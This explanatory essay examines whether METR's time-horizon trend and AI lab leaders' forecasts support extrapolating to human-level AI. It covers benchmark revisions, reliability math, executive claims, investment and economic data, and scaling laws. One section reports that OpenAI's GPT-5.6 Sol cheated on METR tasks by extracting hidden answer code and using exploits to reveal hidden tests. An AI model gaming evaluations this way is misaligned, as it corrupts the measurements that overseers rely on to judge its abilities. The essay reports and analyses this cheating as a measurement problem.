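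The estimates changed because METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, not because of new models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new suite is better overall. Changing some of the tasks shifted the measured pace by about a fifth, which suggests that such measurements are imprecise.

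*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the same change by comparing seven models that have horizons on both suites. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of one unit on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 units on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The figure would be 1 if the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. A ratio of 1.2 shortens a doubling time of 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR measured. So the faster trend since 2023 is largely what one would expect from stretching the scale, though seven models are too few to establish which scale is right.

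METR published a larger revision, often called TH2, in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best models' horizons are near a 40-hour work week. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also included tasks requiring more judgment, on which models remain weaker.

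A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January release, had already reported this pace, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

METR's record is also incomplete because METR has limited staff and skips some models. In mid-2026, it still had no horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps would distort the trend if METR tended to skip disappointing models, but they could hardly explain growth from a few minutes to many hours. The first condition of the extrapolation, that the trend is real, seems to hold for tasks of this kind.

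### From a work week to a work year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty 40-hour weeks, so going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings. The table starts at 40 hours in November 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year | Time to a work year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2025 paper | 3.3-fold | 40 months | early 2030 |
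| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 7-fold | 24 months | late 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | 20 months | mid-2028 |
| 89 days | TH1.1, models since 2024 | 17-fold | 16 months | spring 2028 |

This is the most concrete form of the extrapolation, and dated scenarios such as *AI 2027* rest partly on similar arithmetic. The projected date depends little on the starting point. If the true horizon in November was only 20 hours, the date is later by one doubling time, which is less than four months at the faster recent pace. The date depends much more on which doubling time is used, since the old one makes it well over a year later than the new one.

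Forecasts also depend on which curve is fitted to the data. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown expected from an S-curve. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the TH1.1 data and finds almost no difference in how well they predict results left out of the fit, even though their forecasts for the future differ widely. The dates in the table depend on choosing one of these curves, which requires an assumption about what drives progress.

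A time horizon of a work year would also be hard to measure. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that last eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. It pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 to $200,000 and take a year, and METR normally wants several attempts. By the time the results were in, the models would have changed a great deal. Long horizons will probably depend on estimated human times for as long as the trend lasts, and the estimates will matter most at the task lengths that people want to forecast.

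### What higher reliability costs

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting the 50% horizon to stricter ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where minutes are again human time. Its chance of surviving to the end then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

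$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability $q$ is $h \log_2(1/q)$. For $q = 0.99$, this is about 1.45% of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours | Extra doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 13 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 15% | 6 hours | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1.45% | 35 minutes | 6.1 |

On this model, an agent that completes week-long tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about half an hour. Doing a year's work at 99% would take nearly 12 doublings from today, instead of 5.6 for 50%. That pushes the date from 20 months away to 42 at the faster pace, and from 40 months to about 82 at the slower one. If the failure rate keeps halving on schedule, requiring 99% reliability adds the same delay of about six doublings whatever the length of the task.

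METR's 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The gap was far larger for Claude Opus 4.6. Before the March correction, METR first estimated its horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% and just over one hour for 80%, while a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of more than four and a half hours.

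One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model fails some short tasks however often it tries, which pulls its success rate below 80% at short lengths, but it finds some long tasks easy, which keeps the rate from collapsing at longer ones. The success curve is therefore flatter than a constant failure rate would produce, even if the failure rate is constant within each task.

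The other reason is how the curve is fitted. METR's curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens to fit those successes and can then cross the 80% line at a shorter task length. METR (2026) acknowledges that an improvement on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon this way, and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The full title of the post on METR's trajectories calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off".

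So the 80% figures are poor evidence either for or against Ord's model. Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence, because the difficulty stays the same while the outcome varies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) analyzes METR's published runs in this way. Its conclusions still depend on several assumptions, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and errors in the human times can bias its estimates.

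METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result. For GPT-5, extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives about 30 seconds, while Ord's formula gives two minutes. Both are guesses, since there is little data in that range. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. That is plausible, but the 80% estimates are weak, which makes the similarity less convincing as evidence.

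### How cheating changes the answer

The measurement failed most strikingly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Using its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

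METR normally counts such a run as a failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because the exclusion left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

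The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and this difference depends entirely on a scoring rule. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the difference equals 16 months of progress.

No rule for scoring these runs is clearly right. When the model copied the answer, counting the run as a success credits it with an ability it didn't show, and counting the run as a failure assumes it would have failed if it had tried honestly. The standard rule's estimate of 11.3 hours seems too low, because it puts Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, a model from February, although Sol was close to the top of Epoch's index in September. The estimate of 270 hours is surely too high, because METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

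METR notes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so better-designed tests might reduce the problem. But if cheating becomes more common as models improve, the standard rule will make progress look slower than it is.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are also subject to errors in both directions. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the testers lacked the background that professionals have in their own jobs. But METR also pays bonuses for speed, which shorten the times, and it ignores failed attempts, so a task that half the testers gave up on looks easier than it is.

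*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too. A constant error like this moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would make the work-year date earlier or later by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

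An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks, which cannot be checked with the public data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need, recent models' horizons are too low, and true growth is even faster than the chart shows. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and if experts overestimated them, the effect would be the opposite.

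Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, and this would remain a problem even if the human times were perfectly accurate. The best models crossed that range mostly in 2024. GPT-4o, from May of that year, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The horizon doubled every 80 days over that period, but some of this growth probably took little improvement in ability.

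Growth beyond that stretch is more informative. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, both with wide confidence intervals. Still, a doubling time of 113 days, or about 3.7 months, is very near the rate in the November update and clearly shorter than seven months. The recent speed-up therefore seems to be more than an effect of the flat stretch, although the 89-day figure, which includes that stretch, is probably too optimistic to use for a forecast.

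### Almost everything comes from one source

Costa planned to forecast AI progress from public data but ended up auditing the data. He collected 71 quantitative findings, mostly benchmark results, up to August 2026, and 52 of them (73%) came from TH1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was less diverse than one drawn equally from two sources. Costa notes that the 73% share describes his sample, not the whole field.

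The 52 horizons come from one suite, so they are not independent tests of the trend. They share the same tasks, human times and scoring rules, and a mistake in any of these affects all of them. METR also depends on developers for early or special access. OpenAI had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Only seven of Costa's 62 AI systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon. The chart therefore shows when models improved but gives very little information about why.

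Epoch's index is the best available check from outside METR, and its growth also sped up in 2024, so the rise in horizons is unlikely to be peculiar to METR's tasks. To check the horizon lengths in hours, another group would have to write its own long tasks and pay people to do them.

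## What do company leaders and the press cite as evidence?

Most people hear about the extrapolation in the news, as a forecast from the head of an AI company, rather than from METR's papers. The evidence offered with these forecasts includes test scores, as well as how much code AI writes, how many people use it and how much firms spend on it.

### Forecasts from the heads of the labs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has kept to roughly the same date, with forecasts in 2025 and 2026 that both run to January 2028. At Davos in January 2025 he said AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years, as Kanchwala (2026) recalls in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. At Davos a year later he said that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level"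 research in several fields within two, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. In an early 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thinks AI is a few years from "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the title does not refer to a slowdown.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic mainly cites progress in coding. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. His wording was more modest in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the biggest AI firms. He sees similar gains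 in biology, physics and mathematics.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes larger claims with less evidence. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman also expects AI to design nanobots and space elevators and to end the common cold, but these are further predictions and can't support the first one. As evidence, he cited a rising number of startups in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of AI agents, at a scale that he said was impossible a year earlier. This is a real change in what a few people can get done, but people still choose the goals that the agents work towards.

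His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He stressed the model's ability to use a computer much as a person would, filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving between web pages. Because an era that arrives in pieces has no threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would show Brockman to be wrong.

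Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Yann LeCun went further at the same meeting, saying that language models would never reach it. Hassabis then shortened his forecast three times in nine months. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (known in English as The Paper), is the source for the spring and summer revisions.

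| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast for AGI | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | about 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain, but the direction is clear. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in October.

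What changed his mind is less clear. In January he had listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He thought closing these gaps might take "one or two more breakthroughs". The October coverage does not say which of them had closed. 澎湃新闻 traces part of his new confidence to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. The company reports predictions more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3's on the hardest cases of how drug molecules bind to proteins. That is good evidence about AI in biology, but it provides little evidence about where language models are heading, because AlphaFold is a specialised system for predicting molecular structures.

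Brockman says that AGI is here and Hassabis says that it is two or three years off, but they may have the same opinion of Astra and differ only over what counts as AGI. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

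### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal and was making "strong progress" towards the second.

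By "research intern", OpenAI means AI that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Outside evidence makes this plausible. METR's November estimate of the best models' 50% time horizon is about 40 hours, which is also a few days of work, although METR's tasks are not OpenAI's.

The press picked up the figure that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agent-workdays are the total hours that agents run, divided by eight. An agent running around the clock therefore counts as three workdays a day, so OpenAI would get about 3.1 if each researcher kept a single agent running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

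Other figures in the announcement are more informative. By mid-August the median researcher by agent use was spending over $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. Activity had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown a great deal too.

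OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. An AI classifier graded the results, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well be harder to get right.

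To meet the March 2028 goal, a system would have to decide what to investigate as well as complete longer tasks than the intern. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, they would reach about 870 hours by March 2028, or five months of full-time work. A system with that horizon could still need someone to tell it what to investigate. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use shows growth in every category since January, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents write. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The usage figures therefore support the claim about the intern fairly well, but they are weak support for the claim about the researcher, whose job includes high-level planning.

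### What test results and code can show

Exam and contest results are the most direct evidence of ability. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra includes a long table of scores and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. OpenAI could fairly call this human-level performance on that benchmark, as Kamradt did. Inferring human-level AI from it requires the second and fourth conditions, that the score measures a general ability and that the tested abilities cover everything required. Hassabis disputed the fourth at Davos when he said that proposing an important conjecture is "much harder" than proving one.

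The share of code that AI writes has an advantage over test scores because it comes from work that somebody needed. It shows that engineers trust the output enough to build products on it, which would have been hard to imagine with the models of 2022. But it is a rather poor measure of ability. It counts routine and clever code alike, and it can reach 100% while people still decide what to build, divide up the work and reject what comes back wrong. AI's share can also rise without humans writing any less, because the total amount of code can grow a lot when code becomes easier to write. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on method that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

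The companies also don't define the share of code written by AI in a standard way. "Most of the code" could refer to lines a model typed, lines that survived review, or changes an agent made from start to finish. These amounts could differ a lot, and only the last kind of work would come close to replacing a programmer.

### Users and revenue

In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), reports that the company's products have more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. But a product can win a billion users without being intelligent, as search engines did, and much of ChatGPT is free and funded by advertising. Friar also cites a slightly more relevant study of people on individual plans. Six months after signing up, they sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Those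 new uses are some evidence of breadth, although the figures may leave out people who stopped using the product.

Revenue is stronger evidence than use because it shows that customers are willing to pay. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Few companies have ever grown this fast. The growth shows that buyers increasingly find the models' present abilities useful, but not that those abilities are general, because a firm will pay for software that does just one expensive task well.

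Anthropic's revenue growth also shows the risk of extrapolating an exponential trend. If revenue grew tenfold a year for three more years, it would reach about $10 trillion in 2028, roughly a third of the US economy. Almost nobody expects that. Revenue is limited by how much money customers have, but nobody knows where the limit on AI ability is.

### Investment

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. The same four firms spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

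Company leaders do not spend such sums lightly, and some have seen models that the public has not, so their spending is evidence of what they expect. But they need not expect human-level AI. A data center can pay for itself by running today's models for many more customers. A firm may also reasonably build because it fears being left behind if its rivals turn out to be right, even if it thinks that unlikely.

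Executives' predictions help attract investment, and commentators then cite that investment as a sign that the predictions are sound. Anyone who counts both as evidence is therefore partly counting the same opinion twice. Investment does matter to the extrapolation as a cause of progress, because it pays for the computing power behind the next models as long as the spending continues.

### The effect on the economy

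If AI could already do most of what people do at work, its effect should eventually be visible in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

An earlier calculation of Furman's sounds far more dramatic. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports that if one leaves out investment in data centers and information-processing technology, the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. The two results are easier to reconcile once imports come in. GDP counts what a country produces:

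$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M)$$

Here $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. A company that imports a $30,000 chip adds $30,000 to both $I$ and $M$, so GDP does not change. Most of the buildout spending goes to imports. Subtracting the investment from the growth figures without accounting for imports therefore exaggerates how much the buildout contributed.

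Neither number is strong evidence of what AI can do. Building data centers would raise GDP by just as much if they then stood idle. Productivity is the relevant measure, and Furman calls the signs of gains there "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is, if anything, more doubtful. US output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The think tank compares this with growth of 0.07% in utilization-adjusted total factor productivity, which is what remains after accounting for more labour and equipment and for more intensive use of both.

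This is evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence against the extrapolation. The data stop before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, and new technologies usually take a while to show up in such figures. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes a typical sequence in which capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and only then does productivity measurably rise. By that account, the US was somewhere in the middle stage in 2026. Such a lag could explain small gains for a few years, but if it could explain them indefinitely, the claim of a transformation would fit any data.

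Altman expects AI to lower prices so much that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life goes up a lot. That could happen, since GDP measures cheap or free things badly. But weak GDP growth would then not by itself count against his forecast, so he would need to name something else that would.

### How news coverage carries the argument

*MIT Technology Review* called METR's time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close, people worried about safety cite it as evidence that catastrophe is close, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart does not measure how close AGI is, and it has no data on jobs or the chance of an AI takeover.

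Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quotes in an article on common myths about the chart. Headlines tend to leave out METR's caution about long horizons, which is that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. An employer therefore could not infer from a horizon of several months whether an agent could do several months of a normal job.

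The chart spreads easily because it turns a complicated measurement into a length of time that anyone can picture. "AI can do a week of work" is a natural summary of a 40-hour horizon, but it omits the 50% success rate, the restriction to tidy software tasks, and the fact that 40 hours is how long a human newcomer would take. Some retellings also change the details. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the magazine's article of 20 November on METR's update, says that the original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, but METR's paper of March 2025 gave seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

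Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the research itself is flawed, as well as the summaries of it. It objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. It treats the chart's fame as a sign of how easily flawed research persuades even experts when it fits a story they already accept. The criticism of the sample is fair, but if it means that all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. The chart doesn't measure general ability or predict what will happen to jobs, but correcting those misreadings leaves the steep rise on software tasks intact.

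Coverage of the leaders' statements loses qualifications in much the same way. Brockman told reporters only that it would be "reasonable" for someone to call Astra the first model of the AGI era, but The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The headline has some basis, since Axios reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but it omits that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Fortune had to amend Forlini's story twice, once to correct the name of the security benchmark on which Astra scored 100% and once to clarify that its ARC-AGI-3 score was 99.9% under some conditions and in the sixties under others.

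### How far to trust the leaders

The people making these forecasts have a lot of money at stake. Belief that human-level AI is near helps their companies raise capital, hire researchers and win customers. Anthropic recently went public, so its chief executive's predictions also matter to shareholders. Two days after OpenAI published its research figures, Friar cited the 3.1 agent-workdays figure in a post about the company's commercial prospects. Gear Live (2026) advised readers to treat the research-intern claim as they would a claim from any company "grading its own homework".

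Company leaders also know things that outsiders do not. An internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and an unreleased Claude was making progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August, months before the public proof. Anyone who dismissed the labs' optimism in early 2026 as salesmanship would have been badly surprised by autumn. But this early access helps a lot in forecasting the next release and only a little in forecasting 2029. If insiders see a model three months before everyone else, then at the recent pace of 14 points a year they are three or four points ahead on Epoch's index.

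A prediction is weaker evidence the more likely the speaker would be to make it even if it were false. If an executive had a 90% chance of predicting imminent AGI when it was near, and a 75% chance when it was not because investors like to hear it, the prediction would multiply the odds that AGI is near by only 1.2. For a more guarded speaker, with chances of 60% and 20%, the same prediction would triple those odds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hassabis's change of mind is more informative than another confident forecast from Altman or Amodei. Although he had commercial interests throughout, Hassabis told an audience in January that the technology his company sells was nowhere near AGI, and by October he expected AGI within three years.

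Some of what the leaders say does not help sales. In the same podcast, Altman said that he was not very confident that AI could safely be left to improve itself, and that governments would need to limit this. In January, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of his own industry, which Kahn (2026) reviews in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Vague warnings about a product's power may also advertise it, as cynics say, but a call for legal limits could cost OpenAI money. It is therefore at least some evidence that Altman believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

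Outsiders can check some of these claims if they have access to the company. A METR study in November found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's digest. This is much better evidence than a chief executive's impression, because METR does not sell models. But the published version was heavily redacted, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

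## What drives the gains, and can it continue?

The third condition for the extrapolation is that the causes of the trend in test scores and time horizons continue. Developers improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that need less of it. Since 2024 they have also used a growing share of their computing power for training on tasks whose answers can be checked and for longer reasoning before each answer. All of these methods have limits, some probably only a few years away. The best reason to expect the trend to hold or even steepen is that AI has started to speed up AI research.

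### What a scaling law predicts

The standard example of a scaling law dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test it:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

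Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the loss is the average error per token, $-\log p$. $E$ is the error that would remain at any scale, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. The other two terms are the reducible error, which falls as the model and the training text grow. The team's fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

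Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to $N \times D$. A developer with ten times as much can therefore multiply both the parameters and the tokens by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The model-size term then shrinks to $10^{-0.17}$, or 68% of its old value, and the text term to $10^{-0.14}$, or 72%. Together, the reducible error falls by roughly 30%. (A 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raises the cut to about a third.)

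For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Each tenfold increase in computing power would remove about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the first would lower the total loss to 1.86. Halving the reducible loss would take nearly ninety times the computing power.

This is why steady gains require inputs to grow by the same factor each year. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of computing power and adds nine units every year. The first year brings a tenfold increase, the second a 1.9-fold increase and the third less than 1.5-fold. Progress slows sharply even though the developer buys as many chips each year as before.

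However, a smooth fall in loss doesn't show which abilities will appear. The loss is an average over all text, and most tokens have nothing to do with, say, multiplying large numbers, so a model could get much better at multiplication with almost no visible effect on the average.

Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. So a gradual improvement in each step can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

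### Practice and longer reasoning

The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because this training teaches a model to succeed at a task instead of to predict text. The labs don't publish how much of their progress comes from it, so outside estimates are indirect. Reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, against 6 for other models, which suggests that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together more than doubled the pace. Their contributions are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well. Toby Ord has argued that most of the recent gain comes from the extra computation at answer time, which someone has to pay for with every answer.

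Computation for reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started as a small share of training computation. Suppose a developer raises that share from 1% to 50% over two years, while total training computation grows fourfold a year. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold. Over the next two years it can grow at most 32-fold, even if it takes over the entire budget. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, the one-off boost from raising the share is nearly used up, though METR's November data show no slowdown yet.

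Learning from success and failure also uses compute inefficiently. Ordinary training corrects the model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt that runs to tens of thousands of tokens may only be marked right or wrong at the end. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the developer has to run about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard for the model but that it can already solve some of the time, and as those tasks get longer, each attempt takes more compute.

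At answer time, a model can reason for longer or make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. But fifty attempts take fifty times as much compute as one, and they help only if something can pick out the right answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics. Real attempts are also not independent, since a model often fails the same task every time.

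How far this can go depends mostly on price. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run costing $1,000 today would cost about $1 in five years. The market price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year depending on the study. Users can therefore buy at least four times as much computation each year for the same money, but must spend more to increase it faster than prices fall.

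Some bills for AI agents have grown at a rate that cannot last. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, the daily bill for the researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use reached $7,500 in mid-August, double what it was five weeks earlier. Another year at that rate would bring that daily bill to more than $8 million. Even if OpenAI's own costs are a tenth of its list prices, as dprkay supposes, the company could afford only a few more doublings.

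### How the inputs multiply

A new algorithm that needs a third as much computation for the same result is as good as three times as many chips. Researchers therefore combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which multiplies hardware growth by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table gives the long-run rates that Genewein and colleagues use. The last column shows each input's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

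| Input | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 45% |
| Effective compute | about 11-fold | 100% |

Algorithms are thus the largest contributor, even on a cautious estimate. Ho and colleagues put algorithmic growth nearer sixfold for modern models, which would raise algorithms' share to 58%. The improvement comes mostly from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). That makes continued improvement more plausible, since it doesn't depend on any one team making a breakthrough.

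If spending on hardware stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, about 62% of its previous rate on a logarithmic scale. Growth would probably slow more than that, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

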